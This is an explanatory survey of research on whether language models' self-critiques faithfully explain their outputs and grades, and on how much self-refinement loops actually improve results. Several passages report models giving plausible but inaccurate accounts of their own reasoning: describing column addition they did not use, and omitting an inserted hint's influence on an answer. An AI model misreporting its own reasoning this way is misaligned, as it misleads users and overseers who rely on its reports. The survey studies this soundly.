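# Self-generated explanations as a guide to rewriting: what better outputs show about faithfulness

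## The loop of explaining and rewriting, and what "faithful" means

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and it can also comment on what it has written. A user can ask what is wrong with an essay or computer program the model wrote, then ask for a new version that takes the comment into account. Developers build this procedure into writing tools and other software in the hope that the second version will be better. People also read the comment as an account of why the model did what it did. An improvement in the text need not be evidence that this account is true, although someone who has watched the text improve may well believe it.

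Suppose a student asks a model for a short essay in favour of closing a city centre to cars, then asks the model to grade it. The model gives the essay 5 out of 10 and comments that it lacks evidence. The student asks for a rewrite. The model now has the essay and the comment in its prompt (the text it receives as input), and it writes a version with figures on air quality and shop takings, which it grades 7.

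In this example, the essay is the first output, y0, and its grade of 5 is the first evaluation, s0. The comment about evidence is the explanation, e. The new version is the rewrite, y1, and its grade of 7 is the second evaluation, s1. One model produces all five here, but s0 and s1 can also come from a person, a second model or a mechanical checker, such as a suite of software tests. A model that supplies these evaluations is called a judge.

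In two working systems, a person writes y0 and a model gives feedback on it, so it would make no sense to ask the model why it wrote y0. In *iRULER* (2026), a writing tool, the model scores the draft on each criterion of a rubric, justifies the scores and suggests changes, and the person revises. *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) automated more of the loop. GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on students' essays, small language models revised the essays in place of the students, and a separate model trained to score essays measured the improvement. Feedback that the researchers' own evaluators had ranked high led to better revisions than feedback they had ranked low.

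A self-explanation is text in which a model states reasons for its own output or judgement. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) include step-by-step reasoning, lists of the input words that mattered most, and statements about how a different input would have changed the answer. A critique is a self-explanation that identifies a fault in an output and usually suggests a remedy. The student's model produced a critique when it commented on the missing evidence. Producing a critique is a different ability from recognising a good one, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) notes when discussing how to measure the gap between the two.

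### Explanations before and after the answer

Chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, while a post hoc explanation comes after the answer. Because the model predicts each new piece of text from the text already there, only a chain of thought can help produce that answer.

Sarkar (2024) goes further in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the request. Sarkar argues that this second run has no access to information about how the first one worked, such as which activations or training data were involved, so the explanation cannot reflect it. This seems right as an argument that self-explanations are not guaranteed to be true, but it is weaker as an argument that they can never be true. Within one conversation, a model can still draw on internal states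 it computed while processing the earlier text, and even a fresh run uses the same weights, so the explanation may be correct. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make the more cautious claim that the processes behind the answer and the explanation may differ, and that agreement between the two texts cannot rule this out.

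An explanation written before the answer can also be unfaithful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) deals with cases in which the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins, so the written steps lead up to a conclusion they did not produce. How common this is probably depends on the task, since on hard problems the model may need the written steps to reach the answer.

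In the loop, e comes after y0 and usually after s0, so it is a post hoc account of both. (Some judges write their reasons before the score, in which case e could have influenced s0.) But e also comes before y1 and is in the prompt from which the model generates y1, so it can influence y1 the way a chain of thought can influence an answer. An experiment showing that e shaped the rewrite would therefore not show what had shaped the essay or its grade.

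The two roles differ in practice. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that gave it grounds to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. A judge classified each reply as disclosing the hint's influence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. As the title indicates, the reasoning affected the list, but the model's later explanations tended to omit that influence.

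### Faithful, plausible and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that much later work adopts. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings should not be used to measure faithfulness. Human readers can judge only how convincing an explanation is, since they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model.

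The phrase "reasoning process" is vague, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define faithfulness in causal terms instead. An explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. In the essay example, the critique is a faithful explanation of the grade if the lack of evidence is what held the grade down. It would be unfaithful if the judge had responded to the essay's brevity and would have given a 5 to any essay of that length.

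Few real cases will be this clear-cut. Thin evidence might have hurt the essay a little and brevity a lot, in which case a critique that blames thin evidence is true but leaves out the larger cause. Barez and colleagues would fault it as incomplete, although they do not require an explanation to list every internal computation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to differ somewhat from the process it describes, because it simplifies that process. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. A flat verdict of "unfaithful" is too easy to reach, because one counterexample is enough.

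*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third quality, utility, to faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps a user towards a goal. In the loop the goal is a better text, so we can call e useful in a narrow sense if including it in the prompt makes the later output better than it would otherwise have been. The rise from 5 to 7 does not establish that e was useful in this sense, because the model might have reached 7 on a second attempt without a critique.

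An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another, and there are examples in both directions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), summarised in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The study found parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and another that determined its last digit. When a user asks the model how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, and a child who followed it would get the right answer, but it is not how the model did the sum.

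*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a true reason does not help. A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are over the legal limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact bars it under the rules. A language model, with the rules and the application in its prompt, correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again, and is refused because of the home. Among explanations of refusals with several possible grounds that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant still refused after acting on them. Arunkumar V could compute the true reasons exactly because the decisions followed explicit rules, but there are no such rules to consult for a judge's grade of 5.

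Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system designed to give useful but unfaithful explanations. Its highlights are presented as the words that mattered to a model's answer, but they are random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights shows what the model relied on.

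### What the explanation is an explanation of

So far "faithful" has mostly meant faithful to the grade. Other meanings are possible, because e might explain any of several things in one round of the loop, and the same sentence can be true of one and false of another.

| Question | A possible answer in the essay case | What the answer has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model write y0 as it did? | It left out figures because the student asked for a short essay. | The influences on the model as it generated the essay |
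| Why did the judge give s0? | It gave 5 because the essay lacks evidence. | The influences on the first grade |
| What did the model change in y1? | It added figures on air quality. | The differences between the two texts |
| Why is s1 higher than s0? | The grade rose because of the new figures. | Whatever made the second grade differ from the first |

Anyone can check an account of the changes in y1 by comparing the two versions. Checking an account of why s1 is higher takes more than this comparison, because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. The new essay may also be longer and smoother, and the judge may have responded to that. The main question, though, is whether e correctly explains y0 or s0. Both were produced before the model wrote e, through computations that the reader of e cannot see.

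A critique such as "The essay lacks evidence" is a claim about the essay, not about why it received its grade or why the model wrote it that way. It can be correct even if the judge's grade depended on something else. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that a correct argument for solving the task is different from an accurate description of how the model decided. The critique explains s0 only when the model or its reader adds that the lack of evidence is why the essay got 5. It is even further from explaining y0, since knowing that an essay lacks evidence does not explain why the model left it out.

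Evaluations of feedback tend to check only what it says about the essay. Chu and colleagues rate feedback on whether it refers to specific passages, offers changes a student could make, and fits the rubric's description of the score. These are sensible requirements for a teacher's comment, but a comment could meet all of them without mentioning what led the scorer to the score. Research on judges has had a similar gap. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that earlier studies either did not evaluate judges' written reasons or looked at qualities such as coherence and consistency, but not faithfulness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examines faithfulness directly, for judges that evaluate competing summaries of a document.

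### The inference from a better rewrite

The inference at issue is that the reason the model gave for the low grade was the real one, because the grade went up when the model rewrote the essay guided by that reason.

People argue like this all the time, and often they are right to. A mechanic blames the fuel pump, replaces it, and the car starts. If missing evidence really did hold the grade down, then adding evidence ought to raise it, and it did. The hypothesis made a prediction and the prediction came true. How much that is worth depends on how likely the rise would have been if the hypothesis were false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, with F for "e is a faithful explanation of s0":

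odds of F after the rise = odds of F before × P(s1 > s0 | F) / P(s1 > s0 | not F)

If the grade would seldom rise after a rewrite based on a false explanation, the fraction is large and the rise is good evidence. But if rewrites usually earn higher grades whatever the critique contains, the fraction is close to 1 and the rise is almost no evidence about why the judge gave 5. The mechanic's inference is good because cars with broken fuel pumps do not usually start when someone changes the battery. Whether a language model's rewrites similarly fail to raise the judge's grade when the explanation is false is an empirical question.

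People had already made a similar inference about chain of thought. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, models that wrote out their steps got more questions right, and the text looked like reasoning, so people took it for the reasoning behind the answer. Some researchers still do. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation. In medical AI, the figure was 14 papers out of 35. These are rough counts, since the classifier saw only excerpts of each paper, but they suggest that a substantial share of published work relies on this assumption.

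The pull comes partly from how people treat one another's explanations. Šekrst and Geld recall the choice-blindness experiments that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice and fluently explained a choice they had not made. The experimenters could catch the error because they had a record of the original choice. In the essay loop, the student has a record of the grade but not of its cause, so a false explanation of the 5 would look just like a true one.

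For some purposes this may not matter much. A student who wants a better essay can read y1 and decide whether it is better, whatever led the judge to give 5. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think self-explanations can be valuable as arguments for people to weigh, even while their faithfulness is in doubt, but also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are easier to reconcile once the action is specified. A school that decides to use the same judge on a thousand more essays because its stated reasons sound fair is relying on those reasons to be what determines the grades.

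## How models explain and rewrite their own outputs

The rate at which rewrites earn better grades partly determines how much a better grade reveals about the reason for the first one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *REFINEBENCH* that users requested some kind of revision in about 10% of 159,134 real ChatGPT queries. Researchers have also automated revision, using methods that differ in the information they give the model when it rewrites.

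### The Self-Refine algorithm

The best-known version is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses a single model for every step, without further training. The model receives three prompts in turn, each with a few worked examples of the task.

1. The model receives the first prompt and the task, x, and writes y0.
2. It receives the second prompt, the task and its latest output, and writes feedback, which is the explanation e.
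3. The loop stops if it has reached a set number of rounds, or if the feedback contains a signal (such as a high enough score) that the output needs no more work.
4. Otherwise the model receives the third prompt, the task and the whole history of outputs and feedback. It writes a new version and returns to step 2.

If M is the model and t counts the rounds from zero, the rewrite is:

y(t+1) = M(rewriting prompt, x, y0, e0, y1, e1, …, yt, et)

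The history is meant to help the model avoid repeating earlier mistakes. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and normally kept the last version, so a bad final rewrite could replace a better earlier one. For tasks such as inventing acronyms, where one quality can improve while another gets worse, the model also scored several aspects of each version to help select the output.

The worked examples given to the model include feedback that identifies a specific fault and proposes a fix. In one case the model has written a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback attributes the program's slowness to the loop and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewrite then uses. Nobody comments on the model's own draft, but the people who wrote the examples have already shown it what an improvement looks like.

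### Keeping explanations for later attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop for agents, which are models that act in several steps, such as searching Wikipedia or moving objects around a simulated house. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, also a language model, reads the attempt and its score, then writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The reflection goes into a memory that usually holds one to three reflections, and the actor tries again with the memory in its prompt. The loop repeats until the evaluator judges an attempt correct.

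Self-Refine edits a draft, whereas a Reflexion agent starts the task again. In the household tasks, the simulated house resets, but the agent keeps its written reflections. The evaluator can also give the model information it did not have. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent learned whether it was right. In the household tasks, a simple rule could trigger a reflection, for example when the agent had taken more than 30 actions.

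Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 percentage points on the household tasks, 20 on HotPotQA and up to 11 on a set of Python programming problems. These were large improvements in 2023, but the HotPotQA agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall.

Dewri's *GIER* gives the model a standard to meet, in the form of short descriptions of possible faults, called gaps, that a person writes. One gap, for questions about privacy policies, describes answers that stray into themes the question did not raise. In each round the model scores its latest output from 0 to 10 on every gap, explains each score, combines the explanations into a plan and revises the output. The next revision prompt includes all its earlier analyses, explanations and outputs. Here e is explicitly an account of s0, because the model gives the score first and then its reasons.

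Dewri tested the method on 100 examples from each of three tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a scientific abstract supported a claim and quote the evidence. GPT-4.1 found 63% of the expected sets of evidence with an ordinary prompt, 74% when the gap descriptions were added to that prompt, and 85% after the rounds of revision. The accuracy of its verdicts hardly changed, from 91% with the ordinary prompt to 92% after revision.

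Revision worked less well on the privacy questions. GPT-4.1 had to pick out the sentences of a policy that answered a question, or report that the policy did not answer it. Revision raised the share of relevant sentences it found from 45% to 66%, but the share of its selections that were relevant fell from 68% to 53%. It wrongly answered 21 of the 50 unanswerable questions before revision and 33 after. Whether the outputs improved depends on whether the user minds missing a relevant sentence more than reading an irrelevant one.

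### What the first experiments found

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. The gains were uneven, as GPT-4's results on six of the tasks show.

| Task | Measure | First output | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
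| Inventing an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | Programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue scores add up to 100 because they are shares of evaluators' preferences. Evaluators saw both replies and preferred the refined one about three times in four. If the two replies had been equally good, each would have scored about 50. The 49-point gain is the gap between the two shares, so it can't be compared directly with a rise in the number of maths problems solved.

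GPT-4 had little room to improve on the maths problems, but weaker models gained no more than it did. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. It had solved only about 75% of them, so it must have approved wrong answers to at least 19% of the problems. When the model had outside information about which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

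Madaan and colleagues also read 70 cases from the maths and program-speed tasks, half of them failures. In 33% of the failures, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the rewrite was faulty. In 33% of the successes, the output improved even though the feedback was partly wrong.

The table compares rewrites with first attempts, so it does not show how much the model would have gained by trying again without feedback. Madaan and colleagues tested this separately on some of the tasks, and Self-Refine did better than both rewriting without feedback and making four fresh attempts.

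### Larger gains in CorrectBench

Later researchers tested the same methods on newer models and harder questions. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench, which covers commonsense questions, mathematics and programming. They ran Self-Refine on nine models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It raised average scores by about 1 point on everyday commonsense questions and by between 5 and 8 points on three sets of maths problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average score rose from 18.6% to 40.7%.

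The GPQA result is the best evidence in these studies that a model can correct hard answers unaided, but the low starting scores make it less certain. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet six of the nine models started below that, including Qwen2.5-7B at 7.5%. Scores this low suggest that lack of knowledge was not the only problem. Perhaps the grader did not accept the form of some answers, which a rewrite could also have fixed. If the scores are sound, this cannot explain all of the improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet started above the guessing rate, at 32%, and reached 59%.

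The results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raise a similar doubt. In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues found that Self-Refine raised GPT-3.5's score from 79% to 98%, while Madaan and colleagues had found a gain of 0.2 points for ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model, on the same kind of problem. Tie and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 reached 97% when simply asked to reason step by step. The low starting score may have been due more to the basic prompt than to mistakes that a critique was needed to find.

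It is also unclear how long the loop ran, because Tie and colleagues give no stopping rule for Self-Refine. Their worked example went through eight attempts, twice the maximum that Madaan and colleagues allowed. The question in that example is about a polynomial, but the attempt they print discusses a program for counting parked cars. I would not put much weight on the exact size of these gains.

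### Finding a fault and fixing it

Lee and colleagues' RefineBench benchmark separates two abilities that a successful critique combines. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 judges each answer against its checklist, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

When 34 models had to improve their answers alone, few made much progress. Over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%. The models were instructed to keep refining their answers, or to reply with a stop marker if nothing was left to improve. Because they were not asked for a written critique, the test measures unaided revision in general. A model that first had to write out its criticisms might have done better.

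Lee and colleagues then gave two models the full checklist without marking which items they had failed. Both scored about 44 points higher than they had unaided. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. In another test, the models received only the items they had failed, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. When the models received half of the items, they addressed those but continued to struggle with the rest.

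Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often repair an answer but struggle to identify what needs repair. That fits the Self-Refine study, where the rewriting step seldom caused the failures. But the 44 points do not measure fault-finding alone, because the checklist can also give the correct answer. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers then edited it. One item, for a question about mimicry in animals and plants, is whether the response lists only the correct triplets, which the item gives as 1, 4 and 8. A model with that item in its prompt can copy the answer without finding its mistake.

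Other items reveal much less of the answer. One item for a statistics problem checks whether the response correctly judges each of six statements, leaving the model to work out the judgements. Some faults would be hard for anyone to find unaided, just as a student can write a good essay and still fail an item because the question never mentioned a point the examiner wanted. The gain therefore reflects help with locating faults, knowledge of the examiner's standard and, at least sometimes, the solution itself. All-or-nothing scoring enlarges the gain further, since fixing one last item turns a fail into a pass.

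### Models that revise before they answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often check and revise their work in it. Their first output is therefore already a revised draft in a sense. This might make them good at further revision, or the only mistakes left might be ones they cannot detect.

In RefineBench, the scores of reasoning models from commercial labs changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points over five unaided turns, slightly better than most other models. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought became about 70% shorter from the first turn to the second. In one example from the paper, it had stopped trying new approaches by the third turn and mostly reaffirmed its earlier answer.

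A loop that corrects some answers also spoils others. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects, and m the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then:

accuracy after the loop = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than am, where a is the model's starting accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and m is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Tie and colleagues measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a method called chain of verification, in which the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and then revises. Over three difficult datasets, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% would rise to about 67%, while a model that starts at 90% would fall to about 87%. The same method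 can therefore help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, although the rates will not stay fixed as models improve, since the errors that a strong model still makes are probably harder to correct.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, counted how often models corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition mathematics. One round of Self-Refine lowered the average score of o3-mini from 73% to 70% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 61%. Among models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o rose from 34% to 36% and GPT-4o mini fell from 30% to 25%. The worst result was DeepSeek-R1's on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The model corrected a third of its wrong answers but spoiled 45% of its right ones, so its score dropped from 85% to 52%.

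These figures probably make self-correction look worse than it usually is, because Wan and colleagues focused on problems where earlier methods fail. They were also introducing their own method, in which the model describes the task's variables, constraints and problem type in general terms, rather than criticising its draft, and then solves the task again using that description. This raised the average scores of all four models by 3 to 24 points.

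The strongest models in these studies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were released in 2025. Newer models may be better at finding their own mistakes, but we can't tell from these results.

### When a rewrite is likely to be better

Without outside help, the loop has worked best when a model can compare its draft with something already in the prompt. In the task with up to 30 required concepts, the model can look for missing ones, and all three models that Madaan and colleagues tested improved by 9 to 30 points. The loop also did well on writing tasks with many acceptable answers, at least according to the people or models choosing between versions. There is some sign of this in newer models too. On the law questions in RefineBench, unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by almost 8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5, although GPT-5 refined poorly there and did better in mathematics.

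Rewriting is less promising for questions with one right answer, because the model has to recognise an error it has just made. Setting aside CorrectBench, whose gains are hard to interpret, results on these questions range from no change to much worse performance, with an occasional small improvement.

Outside information changes this, and even one word can be enough. If the model is told which of its answers are right and leaves those alone, m in the formula becomes zero and accuracy cannot fall. Search results and other tools also seem to help. In CorrectBench, Reflexion without external tools cut the average score on HotPotQA from 81% to 70%, while Reflexion with them raised it to 88%. Access to facts may not explain the whole difference, because in a printed example of Reflexion the agent also receives a message that its answer is correct.

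The source of the information matters as well as its form. Wan and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes its own checklist and uses the items it failed as feedback. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 69% to 45%, and o3-mini's fell from 73% to 49%. o3-mini scored zero on Game of 24, which looks more like a formatting failure than bad reasoning. The tasks differ from those in RefineBench, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a checklist drawn from a reference answer gives the model information that its own checklist cannot.

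The student's essay about cars falls between these cases. A model can probably detect from the draft that the essay lacks evidence, and it can add figures on air quality and shop takings when it rewrites. But nothing in the process establishes that those figures are true unless the student supplies them or the model can look them up.

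## How much of the gain comes from trying again

Suppose the student keeps the essay that earned a 5, deletes the critique, and tells the model to write a better version. If the new essay also gets a 7, the critique probably had little to do with the original rise from 5 to 7. This is a retry control, in which the model tries again without any explanation.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

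One essay is too few to measure anything, since a single grade can rise for all sorts of reasons. A researcher would take a few hundred essays and calculate four averages. *First* is the average grade of the first drafts. *Retry* is the average after rewriting without an explanation, and *real* is the average after rewriting with the model's own critique. *Placebo* is the average after rewriting with a placebo explanation, which has the form and length of a real one but lacks its relevant content. The total gain then splits into three differences:

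real − first = (retry − first) + (placebo − retry) + (real − placebo)

*Retry − first* estimates the gain from another attempt alone, including the effects of extra computation and any luck in what the model writes. *Placebo − retry* estimates the effect of having explanation-like text in the prompt, which might lead the model to change more or write more. *Real − placebo* is the content effect, the part of the gain that depends on what the explanation says.

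Suppose, using invented numbers, that the averages are 5.0 for the first drafts, 6.2 after a retry, 6.5 with a placebo and 7.0 with the real critique. Of the total gain of 2.0 points, 1.2 come from trying again, 0.3 from having explanation-like text and 0.5 from the critique's content. Someone who saw only the first drafts and the final rewrites might credit the critique with all 2.0. Any of the three differences can be negative, for instance if unguided rewriting tends to spoil good drafts.

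If essays typically gain 1.2 points when rewritten without an explanation, a better grade after a rewrite guided by one is weak evidence that the explanation was true.

The subtraction works only if the explanation is the sole difference between the two conditions. *DeFAb* (2026), which concerns models that propose explanations for anomalous evidence, describes a plan for such a comparison. Every model would make one proposal and one revision, with the same limits and evidence. Half of the revisions would follow an account of what the first proposal implies, and the other half would follow no feedback. The plan also includes recording how much text the models process, because an equal number of calls does not guarantee equal computation.

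The model can retry by revising its existing draft or by starting again without it. Comparing the loop with a retry that revises the draft isolates the effect of the explanation, because the model sees its draft in both cases. Comparing the loop with a retry that starts again addresses the more practical question of whether the effort spent on critique and revision would have been better spent on new attempts.

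### Retrying until the answer is right

Some early experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined this stopping rule in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. When revision stopped as soon as the model's answer was correct, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its score fell to 41.8% after two rounds. GPT-4's score on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the stopping rule and fell to 89.0% without it.

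Random guessing would have produced most of the CommonSenseQA gain. Each question has five options, so a model that answers wrongly and then tries two of the other four at random would find the right one half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

A checker that knows the answers is less of a problem if every condition in the experiment has one. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on thirteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. The tasks were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (BBEH Linguini) and coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a checker stopped it at the first correct answer.

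In the retry condition, Cupiał and colleagues prompted the model to correct its previous solution after a wrong answer. In the self-feedback condition, the model first took the role of a teacher and identified the mistake without revealing the answer, then revised its solution with that feedback in the prompt. The researchers also had every model write feedback for every other model. The table gives the average gains between the first attempt and the tenth, in percentage points.

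| Task set | Retry | Self-feedback | Average over all teachers | Best teacher for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, the gain from retrying was 84% as large as the gain with self-feedback. The remaining 4 points combine the placebo and content terms, because the experiment had no placebo condition. Across the four task sets, self-feedback added between 1.5 and 6.0 points to the gain from retrying. (The text of the paper gives a lower minimum, 0.1, but its results for individual models average to the figures in the table.)

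Results varied widely between models around these averages. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with its own feedback and 24.6 by retrying, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 with its own feedback and 14.3 by retrying. Six of the thirteen models gained less with their own feedback than by retrying. Mistaken diagnoses may have led them away from solutions they would otherwise have found. That would fit Madaan and colleagues' finding that faulty feedback caused most of Self-Refine's failures.

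Feedback from other models helped more, but the last column overstates how much. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results, so some of those teachers probably came out best by luck. In a few cases the best teacher was the model itself. The average over all teachers avoids this selection, and on Omni-MATH it is still 7.6 points above retrying. The choice of teacher mattered much less than which model did the revising, which accounted for roughly four-fifths or more of the variation in gains.

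Omni-MATH and Linguini are better tests of self-explanation than Codeforces and ARC. On Codeforces and ARC, the teacher could also see output from the checker, such as which program test had failed, so even self-feedback could contain outside information. On ARC, Gemma4-31B also solved 53.3% of the puzzles at its first attempt in the self-feedback condition but only 10.5% in the retry condition. Neither first attempt involved feedback, so something else about the two runs must have differed.

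The checker also makes retrying look more effective than it would be for most users. It prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and ten attempts give the model many chances to find a right answer. If a model had a 10% chance of solving a problem on each of ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 65% of the time. The attempts here were not independent, because the model could see its previous solution, but extra attempts still give it more chances to succeed. A programmer with good tests can benefit from this kind of retrying, but someone who can't recognise the right answer has to decide when to stop without that help.

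Retrying can also fall well short of specific feedback. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. The control replaced each specific correction with a notice that the translation was wrong and a request to try again. All four models scored 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with the specific corrections, presumably because knowing which time interval or condition is wrong helps more here than guessing again.

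### Spending the same computation on new attempts

Ten attempts with self-feedback use more computation than ten plain retries, since the model also writes the feedback. A stricter control would use that extra computation for more plain retries.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of this kind. In self-repair, a model writes a program, which is then run against a set of tests. If the program fails, the model explains the failure and writes a repaired version. The alternative is to generate the same total number of programs from scratch and use the tests to find any that work.

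On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4's success rate with ten initial programs and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues found similar overall trends when they counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of programs, so that explanations were included too.

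Explanations can still help with repairing programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used explanations from human programmers. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 explanations from GPT-4 to be inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from the programmers. Self-repair may have struggled to beat fresh attempts because GPT-4 was poor at finding its own bugs.

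Running tests can show whether a program is correct, but many questions have no such check. Majority voting can make use of extra attempts on these questions. The model answers the same question several times independently, and the most common final answer becomes the result. If five attempts at a sum give 24, 18, 24, 31 and 24, the result is 24. This works when correct attempts tend to agree and wrong attempts tend to give different answers from one another.

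*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared voting with seven methods, including planning before answering, debate between copies of a model, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, then estimated how accurate voting would be with the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, for example, the 7B model used about 2,600 tokens per question with Self-Refine, enough for about five independent attempts.

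There were 36 comparisons because Mirzaei tested only four of the methods at 7B. No method reliably beat voting, and in ten comparisons the method did reliably worse. All ten involved one of three methods: Self-Refine, a version of Reflexion that always retries, or a method in which the model chooses the best of its own eight answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at 7B by the two methods that rewrite answers.

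| Test | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost | Forced Reflexion | Voting at forced Reflexion's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

Self-Refine did no better than a single attempt on either test, despite using almost five times as many tokens. It also only matched a single attempt in three of the four settings with smaller models. These experiments therefore showed no gain from Self-Refine to attribute to trying again or to anything else. Spending the same number of tokens on voting would have raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points at 7B.

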